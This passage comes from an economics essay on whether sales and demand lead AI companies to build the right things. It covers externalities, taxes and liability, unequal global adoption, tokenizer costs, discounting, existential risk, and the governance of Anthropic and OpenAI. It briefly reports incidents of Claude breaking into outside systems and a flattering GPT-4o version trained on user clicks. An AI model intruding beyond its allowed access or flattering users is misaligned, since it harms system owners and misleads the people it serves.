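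AI may create a similar trap in schools. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. The researchers also told some parents about an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later did almost 20% worse on a quantitative reasoning test without it. Among those parents, 57% preferred a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the others. Yet the information had almost no effect on what they would pay for their own child's subscription. An AI company that looked only at sales would have missed this change in parents' views.

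Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that Americans gain $172 billion a year from generative AI. Like the $55 for TikTok, this figure is based on what people would accept to give it up alone. If everyone gave it up together, the total might be much smaller, or it might be larger if one person's use mostly benefits others. In a YouGov poll that TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so, and they may dislike AI for other reasons.

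### Taxes, bargains and lawsuits

The standard remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou. Such a tax on the price-collecting agent would add $180 to the cost of the persistent version, $90 to the original and $10 to the careful one. The persistent agent would then cost $210 and be worth only $130 to the shop, so nobody would sell it. The original would cost $120 and be worth $100. The careful agent would cost $45 and be worth $90, making it the only version worth selling. With the right taxes, demand would lead the company to the right design.

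But the tax authority has to know how much harm each design does. A flat $90 tax on every agent would drive out the careful agent and leave only the persistent one, which is the worst, still worth selling. Korinek and Balwit suggest that governments could require impact assessments for some AI systems, as they do for highways and airports. Those assessments would help with foreseeable harms.

In 1960 the British economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the people involved can sometimes solve the problem themselves. If the persistent agent visited only one website, switching to the careful agent would save the website's owner $170 in expected damage and cost the shop and the AI company $45 between them. The owner could pay them $80 to switch, and all three could be better off. If the law instead let the owner demand payment for any damage, the shop and the company would choose the careful agent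 to avoid paying, so the law would affect who pays whom but not which design they choose.

In practice the agent might visit 10,000 websites. Each owner would save less than two cents per sale, which isn't worth a phone call, and most wouldn't know the agent existed. Hugging Face could hardly have negotiated in advance over an attack that even OpenAI didn't expect.

Legal liability doesn't require anyone to negotiate or estimate the harm in advance. If a court makes the AI company pay $9,000 each time its agent crashes a website, the company faces an expected cost of $90 per sale of the original version. The company also knows more about its agents than a tax office does, so it's better able to find the cheapest way to prevent crashes. But like customers, outsiders can sue only over harm they can trace, and nobody could prove how much polarisation like that in Mark's case had harmed them.

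Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm when the damage could exceed what it can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agents will do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $20 million a year is worth buying for society. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

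OpenAI could pay for far more damage than this, since Blake put its valuation at almost $1.4 trillion. But a disaster that led to enormous claims might also wipe out much of that value, and a small firm that runs agents on OpenAI's model may have only a few thousand dollars. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy's limit. Beyond that, a company would have to take precautions for reasons other than what customers or courts would make it pay. This is especially true for a catastrophe that also harmed later generations.

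### Benefits that customers don't pay for

Some products also help people who don't buy them, and companies that follow demand build too few of these. Suppose an AI company could build a better storm-forecasting model for $50 million. Shipping firms would pay $30 million for it, and earlier warnings would save people on the coast $200 million in damage. But those people can hear the warnings on the radio without paying, so the company can't collect much from them. It would lose $20 million on a model that does $180 million more good than it costs. If it follows demand, it will instead build an app that sells for $60 million, even if the app helps only its users.

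Korinek and Balwit point out that tools for scientific discovery may benefit society far more than they earn their developer. Altman and Anthropic both hope for such benefits from science, but a company guided by sales will put too little effort into these tools. Governments can address this kind of shortfall by subsidising the models or, where a model produces forecasts, by buying the forecasts for everyone.

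AI can also reduce the help that people give each other for free. When a programmer asks a question on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, the answer can help everyone who has the same problem later, while a chatbot's private answer helps only the programmer who asked. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, a theoretical study, shows that when a chatbot weakens such forums, all users can be worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

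Refusals also affect outsiders. Imagine that a thousand caretakers and one burglar ask a chatbot how thieves defeat a common lock. If the answer helps each caretaker prevent an average of $50 in thefts from tenants, but lets the burglar steal $20,000 more, then answering everyone leaves the tenants $30,000 better off overall. A company that considered only the burglar would refuse. The caretakers' subscriptions wouldn't correct this mistake, because the tenants get most of the benefit and pay the company nothing.

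## Non-users and future people

The tenants whose caretaker learns about locks from a chatbot benefit without paying the AI company. Most of the world's people also pay AI companies nothing, so the sixth premise of the argument for demand, that everyone who matters is in the market, is false as stated. How much this matters depends on how far their absence changes what companies build.

Microsoft's latest estimate, reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), is that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, so more than four in five did not. The estimate may be low, because it implies about a billion users, while OpenAI counts 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT alone. However, some of those ChatGPT users are outside that age range, and some may have two accounts.

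Some people don't use AI because they can't afford it or have no internet connection. Others could use it, but it works badly in their language, and some don't want it.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North relative to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
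| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In late 2025, the number of users per head grew by about 8% in both the North and the South. Microsoft (2026) described adoption as growing nearly twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points. Over the whole period, the number of users per head grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the gap widened only slightly in relative terms.

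The United Arab Emirates leads in AI adoption among working-age people with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The United States is at 33.0% and Thailand at 13.4% (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). Davison (2026) reports in *SA’s AI future is leaving millions behind* that South Africa had reached 23.1% in the first quarter, ahead of every other African country measured.

Microsoft estimates these figures from anonymous data on the use of its own products, adjusted for how many people in each country use other devices (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, reports a strong correlation between the figures and GDP across 147 economies. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

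Use of Claude is much more unequal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. On average, a Singaporean used it about 23 times as much as a Nigerian. India still had the second-largest share of use of any country, at 5.8%, because more than a sixth of the world's people live there. Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45% to 48% by March 2026.

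Lack of internet access may explain up to half of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South, where 11% of people lack electricity. Dividing AI use by internet access implies that about 31% of people online in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and newly connected people used AI at the same rate as those already online there, AI use in the South would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. The newly connected would probably use it less, since people without a connection tend to be poorer.

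An AI company can't reach most of these people by changing how its model behaves, but a model that runs offline on a cheap phone would help some of them. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends such "small AI" for developing countries, meaning affordable tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages.

The American figure shows that not everyone who goes without AI is excluded from it. Most Americans are online, have fairly high incomes and speak the language in which AI companies do most of their work. Yet two thirds of those of working age didn't use AI in the second quarter. If someone has considered a chatbot and doesn't want one, her absence from the market is good evidence that it would do little for her. But her bank may replace its telephone staff with a chatbot, and she would then have to use a product that its developer designed to please the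 bank.

### Languages that cost more

AI companies charge businesses by the token, and some languages take more tokens than others to say the same thing. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of writing. If most of that writing is in English, common English words end up as single tokens. A Burmese word may be so rare in the collection that the tokenizer breaks it into many fragments, some smaller than a letter.

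In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, Portuguese needed 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times, Burmese almost 12 times and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times. A firm offering a service in Burmese would have paid nearly 12 times as much as one working in English to process the same content, and most of its customers would have been poorer. More tokens also slow down answers and make a long document more likely to exceed what the model can read at once.

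OpenAI has since removed much of this penalty for some languages. An example sentence it published with GPT-4o's release in 2024 took 145 tokens in Gujarati and 27 in English with the old tokenizer, and 33 and 24 with the new one. The Gujarati count therefore fell from 5.4 times the English count to 1.4 times. OpenAI used nearly the same vocabulary in the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its GPT-4o examples covered 20 languages, but not Burmese, Shan or any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

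The quality of answers has also improved. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English on a general knowledge test, while GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder one. Use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the half-year when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. GPT-5 also improved in other ways, so better Korean may not explain the whole increase.

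Demand seems to have worked well here, since better Korean brought in new users. But South Korea and Japan are rich countries with tens of millions of potential subscribers. A developer would gain much less from improving its model's Shan, even if each Shan speaker would benefit just as much.

### Drugs for people who cannot pay

Pharmaceutical companies have faced the same choice for much longer. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues counted 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 were for tropical diseases and tuberculosis, which caused over a tenth of the world's ill health.

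Eflornithine is an especially clear case. It cures a form of sleeping sickness that is otherwise usually fatal. But the patients were mostly poor villagers in central Africa, and the manufacturer stopped making it for them in the 1990s, although they needed it as much as ever. Other companies then found that a cream containing it slowed the growth of women's facial hair, a treatment people in rich countries would pay for. In 2001, after pressure from Doctors Without Borders and the World Health Organization, the manufacturer agreed to supply the drug for sleeping sickness again.

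An advance market commitment is meant to create the missing demand. Before a product is available, donors promise to add to the price poor countries pay for it. If nobody makes a suitable product, or no country wants it, the donors pay nothing.

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it did not cover two strains that caused a lot of disease in Africa. The donors required any vaccine they subsidised to cover both.

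They wanted 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million a year for ten years could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received the money as a top-up of $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses, and it had to sell the rest for no more than $3.50 each.

In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme and that health workers had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It's unclear how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. Two of the vaccines were already close to completion when it began, so it probably did more to get factories built than to start new research. Doctors Without Borders argued that the donors had overpaid two large companies. But the delay between the vaccine's launch in rich countries and its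 arrival in poor ones was shorter than usual for vaccines.

Donors could make a similar promise for AI. In the earlier choice between a tool for investors and a crop-disease tool for farmers, people would pay $120,000 more in total for the investors' tool. If donors offered the company a little over $6 for each of the 20,000 farmers who used the crop-disease tool, the company would build it instead. But each farmer values the tool at only $4, so the farmers would rather have the $6 in cash.

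A commitment makes more sense when users' payments understate the good a product does. A baby can't pay for a vaccine, and a vaccinated child is also less likely to infect others. Teaching a model a neglected language might also qualify, because once somebody has paid for the recordings, any number of schools and clinics can use the result. But the donors would have to define in advance what counts as good enough, which is harder for a chatbot's advice than for a vaccine's effect on antibodies.

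### Free versions and falling prices

A defender of demand can reply that people who can't pay get AI much sooner than they get drugs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities, found that about 700 million people, or roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025. More than 70% of their messages were unrelated to paid work. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid subscription.

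Prices have also fallen. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test dropped from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Paying customers in rich countries financed much of the research behind that drop, and a clinic in Malawi benefits without having contributed.

This is a strong reply, because people who don't pay can still gain. It is compatible with the gap Microsoft found, since fast growth from a very low base can still add few users. But low prices give people access only to what a company has already decided to build, so a Shan speaker gains little from a free chatbot that can't speak Shan.

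Scientific discoveries spread in a similar way. Research for rich children made it much easier to develop a pneumococcal vaccine for poor ones, but the first vaccine left out the African strains because its makers designed it for other patients. If AI speeds up drug research, people who never buy AI will benefit most when they have the same diseases as people who can afford the drugs.

### What free users can influence

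Advertising gives a company some reason to please people who pay it nothing, but that reason is stronger for people who are likely to spend more on other things. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 per user in Asia and the Pacific.

Suppose a better voice mode in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, would cost $4 million a year to provide and would give five million free users $2 of benefit each per year. The total benefit to them would be $10 million a year. If the improvement brought in an extra 10 cents of advertising revenue per user each year, the company would take in $500,000 and lose $3.5 million.

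Companies may also value free users because some will subscribe later, or because a large audience impresses investors. Free users therefore had more influence when OpenAI closely watched its number of weekly users. Brockman has now told staff to stop chasing that number and look at revenue, so people who are unlikely ever to pay matter less to the company.

Free users can still shape a model through their behaviour. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a click counted regardless of the user's wealth. Counting clicks is more equal than counting dollars, but it gives heavy users the most influence, and it helped produce the flattering version of the model that OpenAI later withdrew.

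Companies can also ask people what they want. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. An entrepreneur in Nigeria described living "hand to mouth" and hoped to escape that by using AI better. Such interviews can reveal needs that revenue doesn't reflect. But Anthropic invited only its own users, so it didn't hear from people who can't get online or have given up on chatbots. It could hire a polling firm to ask them too, for a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model.

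### What discounting does to the future

People who are not yet born can't click, answer an interviewer or leave for a rival. If a company or government takes account of them at all, it usually does so by estimating future harms and discounting them. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a harm *H* that happens in *t* years counts today as

*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At 5%, a billion dollars of harm in 100 years counts as about $7.6 million.

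| Discount rate | $1 billion of harm in 100 years | $1 billion of harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 million | $137 million |
| 3% | $52 million | $2.7 million |
| 5% | $7.6 million | $58,000 |

Discounting money is sensible in many cases. If someone invests $7.6 million today at 5% after inflation, it will grow to a billion dollars in a century, which would be enough to compensate the victims. But as with the Kaldor-Hicks test, compensation that could have been paid doesn't help the victims unless they receive it. Someone has to set up the fund, and its managers have to leave the money in it for a century. If the harm is human extinction, there will be nobody to compensate.

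Economists often split the rate into two parts, following the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is how fast people are getting richer, and *η* is the exponent in the welfare weights. Together they reflect that a dollar matters less to someone richer. If people in 2126 are likely to be much richer than we are, this is a good reason to count their dollars for less, but if AI leaves most of them poorer, it is a reason to count their dollars for more.

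The other term, *ρ*, discounts welfare itself. A positive *ρ* means that the same pain counts for less just because it happens later. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set *ρ* at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and his overall rate was about 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, preferred a *ρ* of 1.5% and an overall rate of roughly 5.5%. A billion dollars of harm a century from now counts as about $250 million at Stern's rate and less than $5 million at Nordhaus's.

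### Should later welfare count for less?

Nordhaus mainly argued that economists should use the discount rates people reveal when they save and invest, instead of imposing their own ethics on everybody. That is close to the argument for consumer sovereignty. But someone who spends her savings at 40 is deciding about her own old age, or perhaps her children's. Her choice is poor evidence of how she thinks a government should treat strangers in 2126, and those strangers had no part in her choice.

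Kenneth Arrow gave a different reason to discount welfare. If every future generation counts fully and there may be very many of them, a small permanent gain outweighs almost any sacrifice today. The present generation might then have to live in near poverty to invest for its descendants. Arrow thought morality can't demand this much and that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them.

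People needn't ruin themselves for the future, but a limit on what anyone has to give up would ensure that without implying that later suffering is less bad. We don't usually conclude that a stranger's pain matters less than our own just because we aren't obliged to spend everything we have relieving it.

The case against discounting welfare relies mostly on what discounting implies. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine that they were about to die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At almost any positive discount rate, her pleasure would have counted for more than their lives. Ramsey himself called discounting welfare "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

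It's often reasonable to give a distant harm less weight because it may never happen. A chemical that might poison people in 2126, for example, will do no damage if somebody invents an antidote first. An analyst should estimate that probability case by case, because a fixed yearly discount rate assumes that every risk declines at the same speed.

### Safety as a public good

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end humanity early or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and earlier work, he argued that markets provide too little protection against such risks because this protection is a global public good. If one country or company makes extinction less likely, everyone is safer, including those who paid nothing.

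For instance, a safeguard might cost an AI company $10 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. If each of eight billion people would pay $20 for that, the safeguard is worth $160 billion to them. But a customer choosing between this company's chatbot and a cheaper one knows that her subscription won't decide whether the company buys the safeguard, so she has no selfish reason to pay more. Pinter's model of firms that ignore their contribution to a common risk has the same structure.

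Most of the people who would benefit from lower existential risk aren't alive yet. Bostrom estimated that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. On that figure, reducing the risk by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation. Future people might gladly pay an enormous sum for this, but they have no way to pay anyone today.

The number depends on a disputed view in ethics. Some philosophers, such as Jan Narveson, hold that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. On that view, people who are never born because of an extinction lose nothing, because they never exist. Even then, extinction would kill everyone alive, and AI could leave later generations alive but much worse off. So Narveson's view greatly reduces the stakes, but it doesn't make market demand a good measure of them.

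### Growth against risk

Neither buyers nor their descendants would want a company to remove every risk no matter what had to be given up. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year there is a chance *p* that it kills everyone. People can use it for *T* years and then stop, keeping what they have gained. They choose *T* to get the highest value of

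*e*^(−*pT*) × *u(c)*

where the first part is the chance of surviving and *u(c)* is the utility of the consumption *c* they have reached by then. Another year of AI raises utility by *g* × *c* × *u′(c)* and costs *p* × *u(c)* through the risk of death. The two are equal, and people should stop, when

*u(c)* / (*c* × *u′(c)*) = *g* / *p*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6, which roughly fits what Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10. So people should use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

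| Exponent (*η*) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2.4% |

Jones's main result is that the risk people should accept depends heavily on this exponent. With an exponent of 1, they should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With an exponent of 2, they should stop within five years, because extra goods such as a second car add little compared with the life they would be risking. With 1.3, which the British government uses in its welfare weights, they should stop after about 12 years, having accepted an 11% chance of extinction. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side would be 5, which is below 6, so people shouldn't use AI at all.

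Nobody knows the real values of *g* and *p*, and the risk probably depends on how carefully companies work, not just how many years they continue. The model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra cars do. If a woman expects to live another 40 years and AI would raise that to 80, she could accept an almost 50% chance of immediate death without lowering her life expectancy.

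Present and future people may disagree most sharply over whether to delay AI to make it safer. If humanity spends 20 more years on safety, someone who is 75 now may die before AI brings cures. Someone born in 2126 gets the cures either way and would much prefer the delay. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that if all future people count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Only the 75-year-old can buy anything, so a market would favour speed even if everyone in it understood the risk perfectly.

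People alive today also have strong reasons for caution. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which implies that an American would pay over $100,000, more than the country's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In a 2025 paper, Jones concluded that even people who care nothing for future generations should probably support spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk. The absence of future people therefore only partly explains why sales undervalue safety. Living customers also want safety, but none of them can get it by choosing a different chatbot.

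### Do investors and parents speak for the future?

Markets sometimes give people a reason to plan beyond their own lifetimes. A 70-year-old may plant oaks that nobody can fell for a century, because he can sell the young woodland to someone who will sell it on. Similarly, a share price reflects profits that a company may earn long after its present shareholders have died. If reckless conduct would lose an AI company customers in 2050, its share price should fall now.

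But investors also discount future profits. If a company's profits stay constant and investors want 5% a year, less than 1% of its value comes from profits more than 100 years away. Even if profits grow by 2% a year, the figure is only about 5.5%. And investors care about future people only as customers. The owner of the oaks gets paid because someone will eventually buy the timber, but no company can charge people in 2126 for having helped to keep them alive.

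Parents are better representatives, since they care how their children's lives go and not just what their children will buy. Their children will care about their own children in turn, so concern could pass down the generations indefinitely, but it weakens with each one. If each parent gives a child's welfare half the weight of their own, someone four generations away gets a sixteenth, and someone ten generations away less than a thousandth.

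Those later descendants also have many other ancestors. A person ten generations from now can have up to 1,024 ancestors in our generation, most of them strangers to each other. Anything one of them does for that person also helps a descendant of all the others, so each has a reason to leave it to the rest. Parents could overcome this by voting for a tax or a safety rule that binds everyone, but not by choosing a chatbot to help their child with homework, however much they care about their great-grandchildren.

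## Revenue as a means to a public mission

An AI company could use its revenue to protect people in ways they can't buy for themselves. People who will live in 2126 can't pay a company to be careful today, and nobody alive now can make the industry safer by switching chatbots. This argument treats revenue as a means to a public mission, and it could hold even if the paying customers were rich, were flattered by the product and regretted using it.

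Askell and colleagues make this argument for Anthropic. They write that commercial success lets the company do research on the most advanced models and gives it more influence on policy and industry behaviour. They call the company's strategy a "calculated bet" because they think that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused developers to be among the leaders. They also think that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure", so they defend earning money as a response to a bad situation, not as the best arrangement.

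For the argument to work, revenue has to give the company influence, and the company has to use that influence for the public. Earning the money has to do less harm than the influence does good, and the need to keep earning must not change what the company is trying to do. Harm is a bigger concern for Anthropic than for, say, a bakery that funds cancer research, because Anthropic earns its money by building and selling the technology whose dangers it wants to reduce.

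### What the money buys

Revenue seems to pay for the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. It has spent a net total of only about $10 billion of their money, so customers have probably paid for most of its work so far.

Influence over other companies is harder to observe. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks this works only for a company at the frontier. The clearest example came in September 2026, when he proposed that the industry slow down and that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised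 the same for OpenAI within hours. Two days later, President Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy", and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) noted that Altman had not defended the proposal since. Anthropic's example apparently influenced a rival, but on a measure that requires a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

Organisations that sell nothing also have influence. Anthropic and the advocacy group Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, both played a key part in SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring leading AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The case for revenue therefore rests mainly on what only a leading developer can do, such as studying the strongest models from the inside and proving to competitors that a precaution is affordable.

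### How Anthropic uses its influence

Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when regulating AI was unpopular. But in October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the draft put Anthropic's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill.

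Anthropic had also written to Congress about incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. It attributed them to a misconfiguration, not to misaligned goals, but later retreated from that explanation. Both cases are among nine complaints by Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out along with Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled both cases better.

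It's often impossible to tell from a policy whom the company meant to help. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China, which may slow less careful developers and also handicap its competitors. A general slowdown might suit it as well, since Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for one, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If he is right, sincerity is not much protection, because people who are sure of their motives have less reason to check them.

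Gifts are easier to audit. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company has committed 5% or more of its shares to a fund for public benefit. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). At that price, 5% is worth $75 billion, more than the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The shares have since fallen by about a third, but the fund could still pay for many tools for farmers in Malawi. However, as long as it holds mostly Anthropic stock, it will lose money whenever the company makes a sacrifice that investors dislike.

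### Would a less careful company take its place?

Even if Anthropic uses its influence well, it is still responsible for whatever harm its models do. Its defence is that somebody else would do at least as much harm if it stopped. The strength of that defence depends on how far a worse company would replace it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's models cause 2 units of expected harm a year, and that careless rivals serving the same customers would cause 5. Suppose also that competition from the careful company may make the others rush, which adds 1 unit of harm.

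| Share of its business that careless rivals would take over | Harm avoided by staying, if rivals don't hurry | Harm avoided by staying, if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.5 | −1.5 |

If rivals would take over all of the company's business when it closed, it should stay open, and the case for staying open is stronger if its example makes them more careful. If they would take over only 30% of that business, the company does more good by closing, unless its influence makes up the difference.

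The evidence suggests that if one company doesn't build a capability, competitors can build it fairly quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, something like it would probably have existed within a year, although an extra year may help the people repairing the software a lot.

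But Anthropic probably makes its rivals hurry too. It has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Those rivals can read the prospectus too, and they have the same reason to do it first.

OpenAI and Google can also each say that someone worse would take their place. If every company carries on because the others would, none of them slows down, even if each would prefer that they all did. They are then in much the same position as the students who wouldn't give up TikTok alone but would pay for everyone to give it up together.

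Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, isn't sure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can build it more safely than your competitors. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do all they can to change the circumstances. Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown is a step in that direction. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic plans to admit evaluators regardless of what others do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That is consistent with its argument about rivals, but it also means that the company can call for a slowdown for years without slowing down itself.

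### Who can hold the company to its purpose

Needing revenue can change a company's aims without anyone deciding to change them. Askell and colleagues admit that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. This incentive is likely to grow with the company's bills. At the third-quarter rate, $800 billion is nearly 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic will need its sales to keep growing quickly.

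Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to help because its directors have to balance stockholders' interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The law in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Courts there will normally accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some sensible person could approve.

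Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Dee, whose café lost $60 to fake reviews, can't use this law, and neither can anyone born in 2126. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

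In practice, the law gives directors discretion more than it imposes duties on them. If Anthropic's directors hold back a model and lose $5 billion in profit, they can tell investors that they were balancing the three interests. They can usually give the same defense to an investor who is worried about their decision to release it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to give power to people without a financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its five trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The seven founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither kind of stock entitles its holders to profits. Outside investors who want faster profits therefore can't take over the company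 by buying its shares.

The same arrangement also shields the founders from almost everybody else. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described an original design in which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. Many of these founders and employees own Anthropic stock, so unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company. But founders who give away 80% of their wealth will keep much less of whatever they gain by putting profit first.

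OpenAI used to be a non-profit that controlled a company with capped investor returns. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI removed those caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time, and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

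The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and had to be satisfied with the plan, also obtained a condition that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. On those questions, the rule is stricter than Anthropic's three-way balance. But when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the rule's enforcers were largely policing themselves. The foundation, like Anthropic's fund, also gets richer when the company does.

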